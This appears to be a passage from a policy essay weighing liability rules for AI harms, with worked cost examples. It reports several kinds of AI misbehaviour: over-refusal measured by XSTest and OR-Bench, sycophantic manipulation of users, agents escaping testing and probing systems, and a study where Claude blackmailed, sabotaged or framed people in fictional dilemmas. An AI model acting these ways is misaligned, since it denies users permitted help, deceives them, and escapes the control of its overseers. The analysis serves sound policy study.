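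The deciding factor in all these variations is whether the user could have caught the mistake, which the category "false output" does not reliably indicate. The lawyers in *Mata* could easily have checked ChatGPT's answers, but Bowen Wan could not. Manipulation can also stop users from checking advice, as when Daniel's chatbot told him that he knew his body better than any doctor. If a rule left him with the loss because the claim about his tea was "advice", it would depend on him taking a precaution that the chatbot had talked him out of.

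### How much of a risky activity takes place

The number of accidents an activity causes depends on how much people do it as well as how carefully. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made this the standard argument for strict liability. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The driver puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that careless. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any extra accidents, and would take the long route only if the view was worth that cost.

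Suppose the feature that manipulates users earns the chatbot's developer $6 million a year. Under negligence, the developer spends $3 million on the safeguard and keeps the other $3 million, but users still suffer $5 million of harm. If users get nothing else from the feature, it does more harm than good, yet the developer has no reason to withdraw it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay $8 million for the safeguard and the harm, which is more than the feature earns, so it would drop the feature.

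Strict liability creates the opposite problem, because users have less reason to limit how much they rely on the chatbot if the developer pays for every injury. Shavell showed that no ordinary liability rule leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. A basic one costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society, because it cuts the expected harm to $200 million, against $2 billion under the basic one.

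However, the developer can lose only its $5 billion. Under strict liability, the basic programme has an expected cost to the developer of $60 million, which is the $10 million price plus $50 million for the 1% chance of losing everything. The same calculation gives $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one, so the developer will choose the basic programme.

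Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive because a developer that takes reasonable care might pay no damages, but his figures only partly support this. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will choose it, because it costs $50 million and the basic one costs $60 million. But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer will still choose the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Under either rule, the threat of damages can't make a company spend more than it expects to lose.

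This limit matters most for misuse and unrequested action, where one incident could injure thousands of people. Wrong advice and manipulation usually hurt one user at a time, and a large developer can pay for that harm.

### Who should pay for misuse?

In a misuse case, the developer's safeguards and the user's behaviour both affect the risk, while the victim can usually do little to reduce it. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier analysed this situation in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005) and concluded that only consumers should be liable if they can afford to pay for the harm they do to others. Consumers who expect to pay for harm will take care, and will also pay more for a safer product, which gives the manufacturer a reason to make one.

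Many consumers can't afford to pay for the harm they cause. Hay and Spier find that if consumers are otherwise alike, the manufacturer should pay only the part they can't. Under this rule, if a fraudster with $50,000 uses a chatbot to steal $1 million, the victim would collect $50,000 from him and $950,000 from the developer.

That rule works less well when users differ, as they do with a general-purpose model. The developer would have to raise its price for everyone, so students and programmers would pay for the harm fraudsters cause. Some harmless users would leave, while the fraudsters, who may value the product more, would stay. Hay and Spier show that making only users liable can then be better, even though some victims would go uncompensated.

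This reasoning applies better to careless users than to violent ones. Someone planning a mass shooting is unlikely to worry about paying damages and would prefer a model without safeguards, so the developer may be the only party whose behaviour the threat of damages can change.

How much the developer should spend depends partly on where blocked users go. Suppose a $3 million safeguard would prevent $5 million of harm from misuse of one chatbot, but users responsible for $3 million of that harm would switch to another company's model and cause it there. The safeguard would then prevent only $2 million of harm, less than it costs. A strictly liable developer would install it anyway, because its own liability would fall by $5 million. A court applying negligence could take the switching into account. But if every developer could avoid liability because its users could switch to a competitor,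 none would install the safeguard.

### Who should pay for unrequested actions?

When an AI agent harms a stranger, the developer could have done much more than the victim to prevent it. The people whose data Hugging Face held could do nothing to stop OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could have spent more on security, but it had no say in how OpenAI trained the agents, how it contained them or how many it ran. This makes the economic case for strict liability stronger here than for the other types of failure, because strict liability also makes the developer consider how much testing is worth doing.

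According to Ramakrishnan, Weil goes further and argues that negligence can't cover harm from behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court could not name a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead with an activity at all can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if doing so creates a substantial risk.

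He seems to be right about the decision to release a dangerous model. His reply is weaker on the question of how much of a lawful activity a company should do. A jury could find that OpenAI should have contained its agents better, but would have trouble deciding that it should have run 400 of them instead of 700.

When an agent harms its own user, as Sebastian Heyneman's did, both the user and the agent's provider can help prevent the harm, so a rule that considers the user's precautions makes more sense than one that always compensates the user.

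### Negligence or strict liability for everything?

Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, even though they can't charge for all the good they do. The manipulative feature discussed earlier earns $6 million and has $8 million of costs. If it also gives lonely users $4 million worth of comfort that the developer can't charge for, its total benefits are $10 million and it is worth keeping, but the developer would still withdraw it under strict liability. Ramakrishnan gives vaccines as a real example of useful products that liability has probably driven off the market.

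Shavell and Weil answer that governments should subsidise activities with such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentives for particular answers. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused code its model wrote would still have reason to refuse requests for that kind of code, however large the subsidy. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would help, and few governments could design one.

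Weil's case for strict liability begins with risk to outsiders. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI and should do more than fill gaps until regulators act. He also thinks carelessness is too hard to prove.

Problems of proof don't automatically favour strict liability, though. In the manipulation example, a developer under negligence can avoid $10 million in possible damages by installing a $3 million safeguard, so it will do so if victims recover more than 30% of what the law owes them. Under strict liability, the safeguard only reduces possible damages from $10 million to $5 million, so victims have to recover more than 60%. Dropping the need to prove fault would therefore improve safety only if it made successful claims much more common. It might, but Ramakrishnan's proposal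 to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction would reduce that advantage by making negligence easier to prove. The comparison also assumes that courts never mistakenly hold a careful developer liable for negligence.

The Future of Life Institute would apply strict liability to every failure of a general-purpose system. *FLI AI Liability Directive* (Fernandez, 2023), the institute's comments on a directive that the European Union later abandoned, gives three reasons: victims know far less than developers about how these systems work; the right level of care is too complex for judges to work out case by case; and developers disclaim responsibility and share too little information, which unfairly burdens the businesses that build on their models. The institute would also hold developers and deployers jointly liable and forbid them to limit their liability by contract. For specialised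 high-risk systems, it would keep a fault-based rule but make the provider prove that it had taken care.

Her second reason is the best of the three, because the table's results for negligence depend on courts making no mistakes. A court that overestimated how well users can check advice would wrongly excuse the developer. But her rule ignores users' precautions, and in the table it costs $16 million, compared with $11 million for a good negligence rule. Her rule is more attractive if users rarely check, and the experiments on warnings give some reason to expect that.

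### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

Strict liability alone can't solve the problem of companies that are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* points out that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident leads to a lawsuit, courts add punitive damages to the compensation, so that the company pays in advance for the risk of a catastrophe.

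Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage, and one in 10,000 such escapes would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm from each escape is $100 million. Under Weil's approach, a court would add roughly that amount to the $10 million in compensation, so the developer's incentive to prevent escapes would reflect the full danger.

Courts could hardly award the punitive damages Weil proposes today. They generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as malice or reckless indifference to others, while Weil wants them to be available more widely. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $100 million is exactly ten times. It also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring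 people outside the case. The proposal would probably need legislation, which companies would also challenge.

The figure of one in 10,000 is also a guess. The policy writer Dean Ball observes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that there are no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk, and sometimes no agreed definition of it. Two juries' estimates of the same risk could therefore differ by a factor of a thousand.

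Weil also concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore make the size of those damages depend heavily on how much preventing the accident would also reduce the chance of catastrophe. Damages would then vary by type of failure. An agent that breaks out of a test could lead to a very large award, while a wrong answer about a herbal tea would add almost nothing in punitive damages.

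The third part of Weil's current framework would require developers to buy liability insurance, in amounts that grow with their models' potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College notice for a talk he gave in February 2026. This addresses insolvency more directly, since an insurer that would have to pay for harm will want to see the developer's safety programme before issuing a policy. Insurance can't cover a disaster that would also bankrupt the insurer.

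### Product liability, or a contract?

Sharkey's argument for product liability rests partly on the information that lawsuits bring out. Regulators can't foresee every danger of a new drug before it reaches the public, and lawsuits give the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for side effects and report them. She expects liability to have the same effect on AI developers, giving them a reason to monitor a model's effects on users after release as well as test it beforehand.

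Sharkey wants liability to fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold equipment for Navy ships without the asbestos parts it needed to work. The US Supreme Court held that they could still have a duty to warn about the asbestos, partly because they were often better placed to do so than the makers of the parts. Sharkey would likewise expect a model developer to act if it learned that customers were adapting its model in a dangerous way.

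In the worked example, the cheapest cost avoider is the user for advice and the developer for manipulation. Her principle therefore gives better results than the label "product". If treating a model as a product made its developer pay for every wrong answer, the cost of advice would rise to $8 million. Most American design claims don't have this effect because they work much like negligence.

Ball would rather leave most of these choices to contract. He proposes that AI systems acting for each side negotiate the terms on which a business uses an AI agent. A developer might cover a florist's losses generously and take on much less risk for a hospital. In return for taking part, AI companies would get protection from tort claims. Ball thinks this would be more predictable than lawsuits, in which a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums and many others get nothing. Lawmakers could set minimum terms,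 and developers would have to publish basic information about their models.

Contracts would work very well for the people in the worked example. Informed users would accept a cheaper chatbot with no compensation for wrong advice, because they can check the advice themselves for $1 million. They would also pay for the safeguard against manipulation, which costs $3 million and saves them $5 million. But a 14-year-old who downloads a companion app does not negotiate with the developer over the model's reward signals, and someone who foresaw the manipulation would be much harder to manipulate.

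Harm to strangers is a bigger difficulty. Ball says the contracts could provide for it, but a developer and a florist have little reason to protect someone outside the contract unless the law would otherwise make one of them pay. He accepts that contracts probably can't deal with catastrophes. As compromises, he would consider a central regulator or a set of industry best practices, either of which would shield compliant companies from most liability. Shielding companies for following industry best practices would be a large concession to the industry, because courts have been free since *The T.J. Hooper* to find a whole industry careless.

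Ball has also proposed a rule that depends on the type of failure. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses his proposal to protect developers from liability when other people misuse their models. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its model, or from a model that escaped from testing and began defrauding people.

### One rule or several?

A uniform rule is easier to predict, so developers can plan for it and insurers can price it. Lawyers also don't have to argue over whether Daniel's chatbot misinformed or manipulated him. In the worked example, replacing strict liability for everything with the graded rule saves $5 million a year. The graded rule is worse if disputes over the type of failure add more than that in legal fees.

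Such arguments are likely wherever the boundaries between categories are unclear. Ramakrishnan considers a proposal to apply strict liability only to "abnormally dangerous" capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably qualify, but it is unclear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated software would, or one that finds them only in simple software. He argues that the sensible way to draw the line is to ask how much risk each model poses and what justifies releasing it, which courts already ask under negligence law.

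AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that the law should not single out AI, because a job applicant rejected for his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. This is a reasonable objection to special rules for AI, but it doesn't support one rule for every type of failure, since the law that applies to people already treats defamation, fraud and careless driving differently.

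In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey say that AI needs several liability rules, although judges have spent centuries replacing many specialised rules with something close to a single standard of care. Depending on the application and the harm, they would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or rules made by legislatures, because they think treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, would usually be unworkable. Whether courts can manage several rules for what looks like one technology is, in their view, an open question. Their proposal goes further than Sharkey's 2024 essay, which concentrated on the case for treating AI as a product.

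Courts could apply different liability rules more easily if the dividing line were observable, such as the kind of harm. Logue proposes this division in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026). Companies would pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, regardless of fault, through a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Benefits would be fixed, and injured people could not sue in tort. For financial and legal advice, he would keep liability for carelessness and disloyalty, and add strict liability for failures to carry out an instruction properly.

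Logue sets three conditions for making a company pay regardless of fault. First, of the parties whose behavior liability can influence, the company must be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Second, liability must have little influence on consumers. One reason it has little is that health insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products. Third, the remaining risk must be insurable. An insurer can pool the risks of strokes and car crashes because they mostly strike people independently, but a market crash hits every client of an AI financial adviser at once.

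Under his rule, nobody would have to decide whether flattery or a false claim caused Daniel's stroke. The scheme would cover the stroke, and Daniel would have to prove fault to recover the $80,000. But the scheme would also pay when a medical chatbot gave a sensible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong, and Ramakrishnan fears that developers would then stop offering such help. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* adds that strict liability this broad would duplicate the insurance many people already have. The paper warns that these people would pay for the extra cover through higher prices, and could end up worse off even if accidents became rarer. Fixed benefits and simpler procedures might reduce that cost, but would not remove it.

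### Fairness and blame

People want liability law to be fair as well as efficient. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge reasoned that anyone who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that if the profits can't cover the damage, the machine should not be running. This argument is most persuasive when the victim is a stranger who had no share in the benefits and no chance to refuse the risk. It is less persuasive when the victim is a user who has had years of useful answers and could have checked the one that was wrong. A manipulated user falls between the two, because he chose the product but did not knowingly accept the manipulation.

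Ramakrishnan concentrates on preventing harm, partly because he thinks ordinary morality and tort law are both deeply divided over when it is fair to impose liability without fault. Even so, he thinks it is arguably wrong to make injured people with good claims prove carelessness in detail so that the public can benefit from learning more of a company's secrets. A similar objection applies to the punitive damages Weil proposes, since a developer that had been as careful as possible might have to pay $100 million for a catastrophe that never happened.

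How much a developer is to blame varies with the type of failure, but that is a better reason to vary punitive damages than to vary the victim's compensation. A company that knowingly rewards flattery because it keeps people online has behaved worse than one whose model occasionally gets a dose wrong despite good testing, and a user who plans a murder is far more to blame than a developer that missed the signs. But Daniel's stroke does him the same harm whether a false sentence or three weeks of flattery caused it.

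## How would graded liability change training and release?

Compensation would reach Daniel after his stroke. A liability rule prevents harm only if the threat of paying changes what developers do much earlier, when they decide what to reward in training, which tests to run and who can use the model. If developers have to pay more for some failures than for others, they will also divide their attention differently.

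### Effort follows the penalty

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the multitask problem, in which an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on what the test covers and less on other things, such as encouraging curiosity. A worker in the model shifts effort between tasks until another hour brings the same reward in each. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a bigger reward for one takes time away from the others. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to weaken or even remove the reward for the measurable task.

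A developer's safety team faces a similar choice. Suppose it has ten weeks before a release, and each week would prevent $2 million of harm if spent on wrong advice or $3 million if spent on manipulation. Victims of wrong advice recover all their losses, but victims of manipulation recover only half because causation is hard to prove. A week on wrong advice therefore saves the developer $2 million in damages, while a week on manipulation saves it $1.5 million. The team spends all ten weeks on wrong advice and prevents $20 million of harm, when it could have prevented $30 million.

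Graded liability could correct this. If the developer had to pay for only half the harm from wrong advice, a week spent reducing that harm would save it $1 million, and the team would switch to reducing manipulation. But a developer can also hire more people, and it has less reason to do so if the law reduces its total liability. Holmström and Milgrom's remedy works better for resources that are hard to expand, such as the last weeks before a launch, than for money. The problem is also smaller if the same training reduces both failures, because the two tasks no longer compete.

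### Refusing too much

A developer's cheapest way to avoid liability for a bad answer is to refuse to answer. For example, an answer might be worth $2 to the user, earn the developer 5 cents and carry $1 of expected harm. Giving it would leave society $1 better off, but a developer liable for all the harm would expect to lose 95 cents, so it would refuse. It would answer only if it had to bear 5% of the harm or less.

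Charging a little over $1 for that answer would solve the problem, and the user would happily pay it. But chatbot companies mostly charge a flat monthly fee or nothing, so they can't add a dollar for a risky question. Users also rarely sue over an answer they didn't get.

A developer facing liability may be able to make an answer safer instead of refusing to give it. If a more careful version is still worth $1.80 to the user and carries only 4 cents of expected harm, the developer earns a cent by giving it and society gains $1.76. Full liability therefore works well when a safer answer exists, but badly when the developer can only give a risky answer or refuse.

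In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which measures over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. In 2024 Cui and colleagues compared many models in OR-Bench and found that those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Developers were apparently achieving much of their models' safety by making them refuse more requests in general, including harmless ones.

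Those models are now obsolete, and more recent figures from real use are much lower. Anthropic uses separate models, called classifiers, to screen conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. It reported in 2025 that an early version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A version described in January 2026 refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would still be 500,000 refusals at a billion messages a day. Refusals are also spread unevenly, because most people never ask a borderline question, while a virologist may ask one every day.

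Before GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained its models to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. With GPT-5 it introduced a method it calls safe completions, which scores the answer instead, penalising unsafe content according to its severity and otherwise rewarding helpfulness. A user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework might get general safety guidance and a suggestion to check the manufacturer's instructions, where an older model would have given either the full calculation or a refusal. The newer answer is the "more careful version" in the example above, and it weakens the argument that liability must lead to refusals.

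The danger of over-refusal is greatest for wrong advice and misuse, because the same information helps many people and harms a few. In these cases, holding developers liable only for failing to take reasonable care, with the value of the answer taken into account, would cause less over-refusal than holding them liable for every injury.

### When the harmful behaviour earns money

With manipulation, by contrast, a developer that doesn't have to pay for the harm has a commercial reason to continue, because a chatbot that flatters its users may keep them coming back. In experiments on 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. But these participants trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

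OpenAI's commercial tests had similar results. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the company had chosen a version of GPT-4o partly because users were more likely to return to it each day, and later withdrew that version for sycophancy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

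If a flattering reply earns the developer 5 cents, has no lasting value for the user and carries $1 of expected harm, making the developer pay for that harm stops the flattery at no loss to society. In real conversations, the trade-off is harder because some users get comfort from a warm chatbot. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful for many users without such problems. He said in the same post that the company would relax the restrictions. Strong liability is less risky for manipulation because developers earn money from friendliness and so have a reason to undo excessive caution, which they lack when a model refuses questions about drug doses.

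### Can developers fix one failure at a time?

Graded liability will work as intended only if developers can reduce the failures that cost them most. The best evidence on this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time.

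Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the test, in which an AI behaved well. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasoning behind the good behaviour, it fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

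A less direct approach, training the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked better. It matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data and produced the best overall score in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its draft answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

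They attribute the original failure to the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools and didn't prepare the models to act as agents. A developer liable only for harm done in conversation, such as wrong advice and manipulation, could easily leave the same gap in its training. Closing the gap may not be expensive, though. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the model didn't need the tools.

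Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about narrow repairs. Claude worked on ten types of failure one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, and improved the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. A company told to reduce one failure can therefore apparently do so with little loss of capability, at least as measured by public tests. Given what happened to Sonnet 4, a court should want to see results in situations the developer did not target.

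In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes in *Teaching Claude Why* came from experiments on older models, so they don't refute his claims.

These findings count against any liability rule that rewards a developer for passing a known test, because developers will train for the test. Damages for actual injuries are harder to train for, since nobody can train a model on the particular conversation that will later hurt someone. The findings also suggest that the multitask problem is real but depends on the training method. A developer that patches failures one by one will neglect those it isn't liable for, while one that teaches a model broader principles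 may reduce several kinds at once. Patches are sometimes enough, though. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one known trick for getting past safeguards, and a misuse suit might blame a developer for failing to block that kind of trick.

### Choosing who gets access

Developers can also reduce harm by changing who uses a model and when. An age limit keeps the most vulnerable users away from a companion chatbot, but it doesn't stop criminals, so restricting access to dangerous abilities is a better fit for misuse. In February 2026 OpenAI began offering security professionals who verify their identity broader access to its models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules inside a model. A developer could switch these modules on for a vetted laboratory and leave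 them off for other customers.

In a staged launch, a developer starts with a limited version or a small group of users and expands if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four versions, each larger than the last, between February and November because it worried about misuse. The approach also suits agents, since an owner can let an agent read files first, then edit them, and then spend money.

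None of this would have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents did their damage before any launch. A rule that applied only to released products would give developers a reason to keep dangerous models in-house for longer, and the models might be more dangerous there if the company had removed their safeguards for testing. Strict liability for unrequested actions would therefore have to cover testing as well.

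Withdrawing a model is the last resort. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it in hours, though users may object, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, so liability would have to influence the decision to publish.

### What changed after the chatbot suits?

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products after families sued, but other pressures arrived at about the same time.

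| Date | Change | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Character.AI raises its age rating from 12+ to 17+ | Sewell Setzer had died in February; his mother had not yet sued |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a crisis-line pop-up and a notice after an hour of use | Setzer's mother sued the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s | Two Texas families sued that week |
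| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Adam Raine's parents sued in August; the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | More families had sued; California had passed SB 243; senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages so that it can restrict what minors see | Seven more suits in November; SB 243 took effect |

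The dates suggest that the suits influenced the smaller changes. OpenAI publicly conceded on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it promised parental controls a week later. It's harder to credit the suits with the most drastic change. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors 13 months after Setzer's mother sued, and it attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. The change was also affordable, because minors made up less than 10% of its users.

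Meta is a rough comparison. It faced no similar series of suicide lawsuits over its chatbots, yet in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. It was under other legal pressure, however, because it was about to go on trial in New Mexico over child safety on its social networks. Lawsuits, publicity and the threat of legislation probably worked together, and the lawsuits also supplied much of what reporters and senators were reacting to.

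It is less clear whether the changes made anyone safer. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies. In OpenAI's own tests, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard for desired behavior in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million users.

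Nearly all the changes in the table concern minors or people in crisis, as the suits did. In the month OpenAI began estimating users' ages, it also launched ChatGPT Health, which invites people to connect their medical records. Scott Winters had not yet sued the company over medical advice. This fits the multitask problem, although OpenAI could answer that many users benefit from health information.

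### Evidence from medical devices

The best study of how liability affects the supplier of a general-purpose input is about plastics used in medical implants. Large chemical companies such as DuPont sold plastics to many industries, including implant makers. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had the money to pay damages. In January 1993, DuPont told customers it was changing its policy on supplying implant makers because of "unpredictable and excessive costs", according to a letter reproduced by Galasso and Luo.

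In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, the products directly involved in the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms also did worse than foreign ones, which could still buy materials abroad, so a general loss of interest in implants can't easily explain the fall.

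The suppliers' innovation didn't suffer, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though they didn't calculate the offsetting gains from fewer product failures. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

AI developers could face the same problem that DuPont faced as a supplier of implant materials. A developer earns little from each pharmacy or therapy app that uses its model, but a patient who can't collect from a bankrupt app may sue the developer for millions, so the developer might forbid medical uses. Unlike DuPont, which had no role in designing the implants, the developer can change how its model behaves in a pharmacy chatbot. A blanket exemption like the one implant suppliers received in 1998 would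 remove its reason to do so. A narrower exemption for developers that supplied a sound model and disclosed its limits would fit better.

Suits against device makers had milder effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to apply to regulators to sell a new device of that type. The decline didn't spread to their other products and ended soon after the litigation did. The companies kept patenting at the same rate, and devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

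This is encouraging for grading liability by type, because it suggests that liability for one kind of product mainly affects that kind. But the behaviours of a single model are harder to separate than devices are. A developer that tries to stop its model from acting as a therapist may also make it worse at comforting a grieving widower.

Device makers may also delay improvements for legal reasons. Lawyers advise them to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because a plaintiff may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. This risk evidently did not deter OpenAI and Character.AI, perhaps because they update their products constantly.

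Liability can also partly replace regulation. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) found that severe injuries did not increase after the United States loosened its approval rules for some established medical devices, and that they fell where manufacturers faced more liability. AI models mostly reach the public without official approval, so this finding is some reason to rely on lawsuits. However, the devices were established types with known risks, unlike a new model.

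### The incentive not to know

Under negligence, a company that discovers a danger and doesn't fix it is much more exposed to liability than one that never noticed. A developer can therefore save money by not looking for flaws. Suppose a flaw will cause $20 million of harm and would cost $6 million to fix. If the developer never looks for it, victims can prove fault in only one case out of five, so the developer expects to pay $4 million. If an internal report describes the flaw, victims will win nine cases out of ten, and the developer expects to pay $18 million. A developer that finds the flaw will therefore fix it, but one that doesn't look saves $2 million and leaves $20 million of avoidable harm to occur.

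Strict liability reduces this incentive because the developer owes $20 million either way. Courts can also reduce it under negligence law by treating failure to run an obvious test as careless. That works for known dangers such as sycophancy, but less well for strange behaviour by agents, where nobody outside the company may know which test was missing.

Medical devices again offer some evidence. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration collected injury reports on about 100 categories of device in a database it didn't disclose to the public. Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits. An AI company that publishes reports of its incidents can expect the same attention from lawyers, which OpenAI received after its reports on Hugging Face.

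The problem may get worse as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Developers will increasingly have to inspect a model's internal activity to learn why it misbehaved. Such inspection is expensive and largely voluntary, and a company might do less of it if the results mainly helped people suing it.

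Several proposals would reward openness with a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for companies that meet set conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers immunity for AI agent developers who accept outside audits and disclose how their agents work. The "stick" is ordinary tort law, and the "net" is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in injury suits. It is not known to have become law.

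Granting developers immunity in exchange for disclosure has a serious drawback, because victims would bear the losses. It also brings back the problem with tests, because if an audit checks for blackmail in familiar scenarios, a developer can train for those scenarios, pass, and gain protection for failures the auditor never examined. Haykel would explore combining the approaches. A fund for victims would at least make immunity less unfair.

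A more modest solution would protect companies' investigations without changing liability. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to approved safety organisations, and patients generally can't use those analyses in court, though they can still use the medical records. An AI equivalent could let victims see the logs and alerts but prevent them from using a company's study of why its agent escaped as evidence. Victims would lose some useful material, such as OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced its agents' probing, but companies would have less reason to avoid investigating future failures.

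A company that sells shares also has a reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue if it hides them. In Anthropic's filing to go public, 93 of the 335 pages covered risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One was that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Such warnings are general and rarely reveal a specific flaw.

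### What insurers will cover

Insurers could in principle make developers and deployers safer by charging more for riskier models, but many are trying to avoid covering the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a business's general liability policy, according to the law firm Fenwick. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system able to create "content or responses". Harm from wrong advice, flattery and help with a crime would all fall under this definition, as would most harm by agents built on such models.

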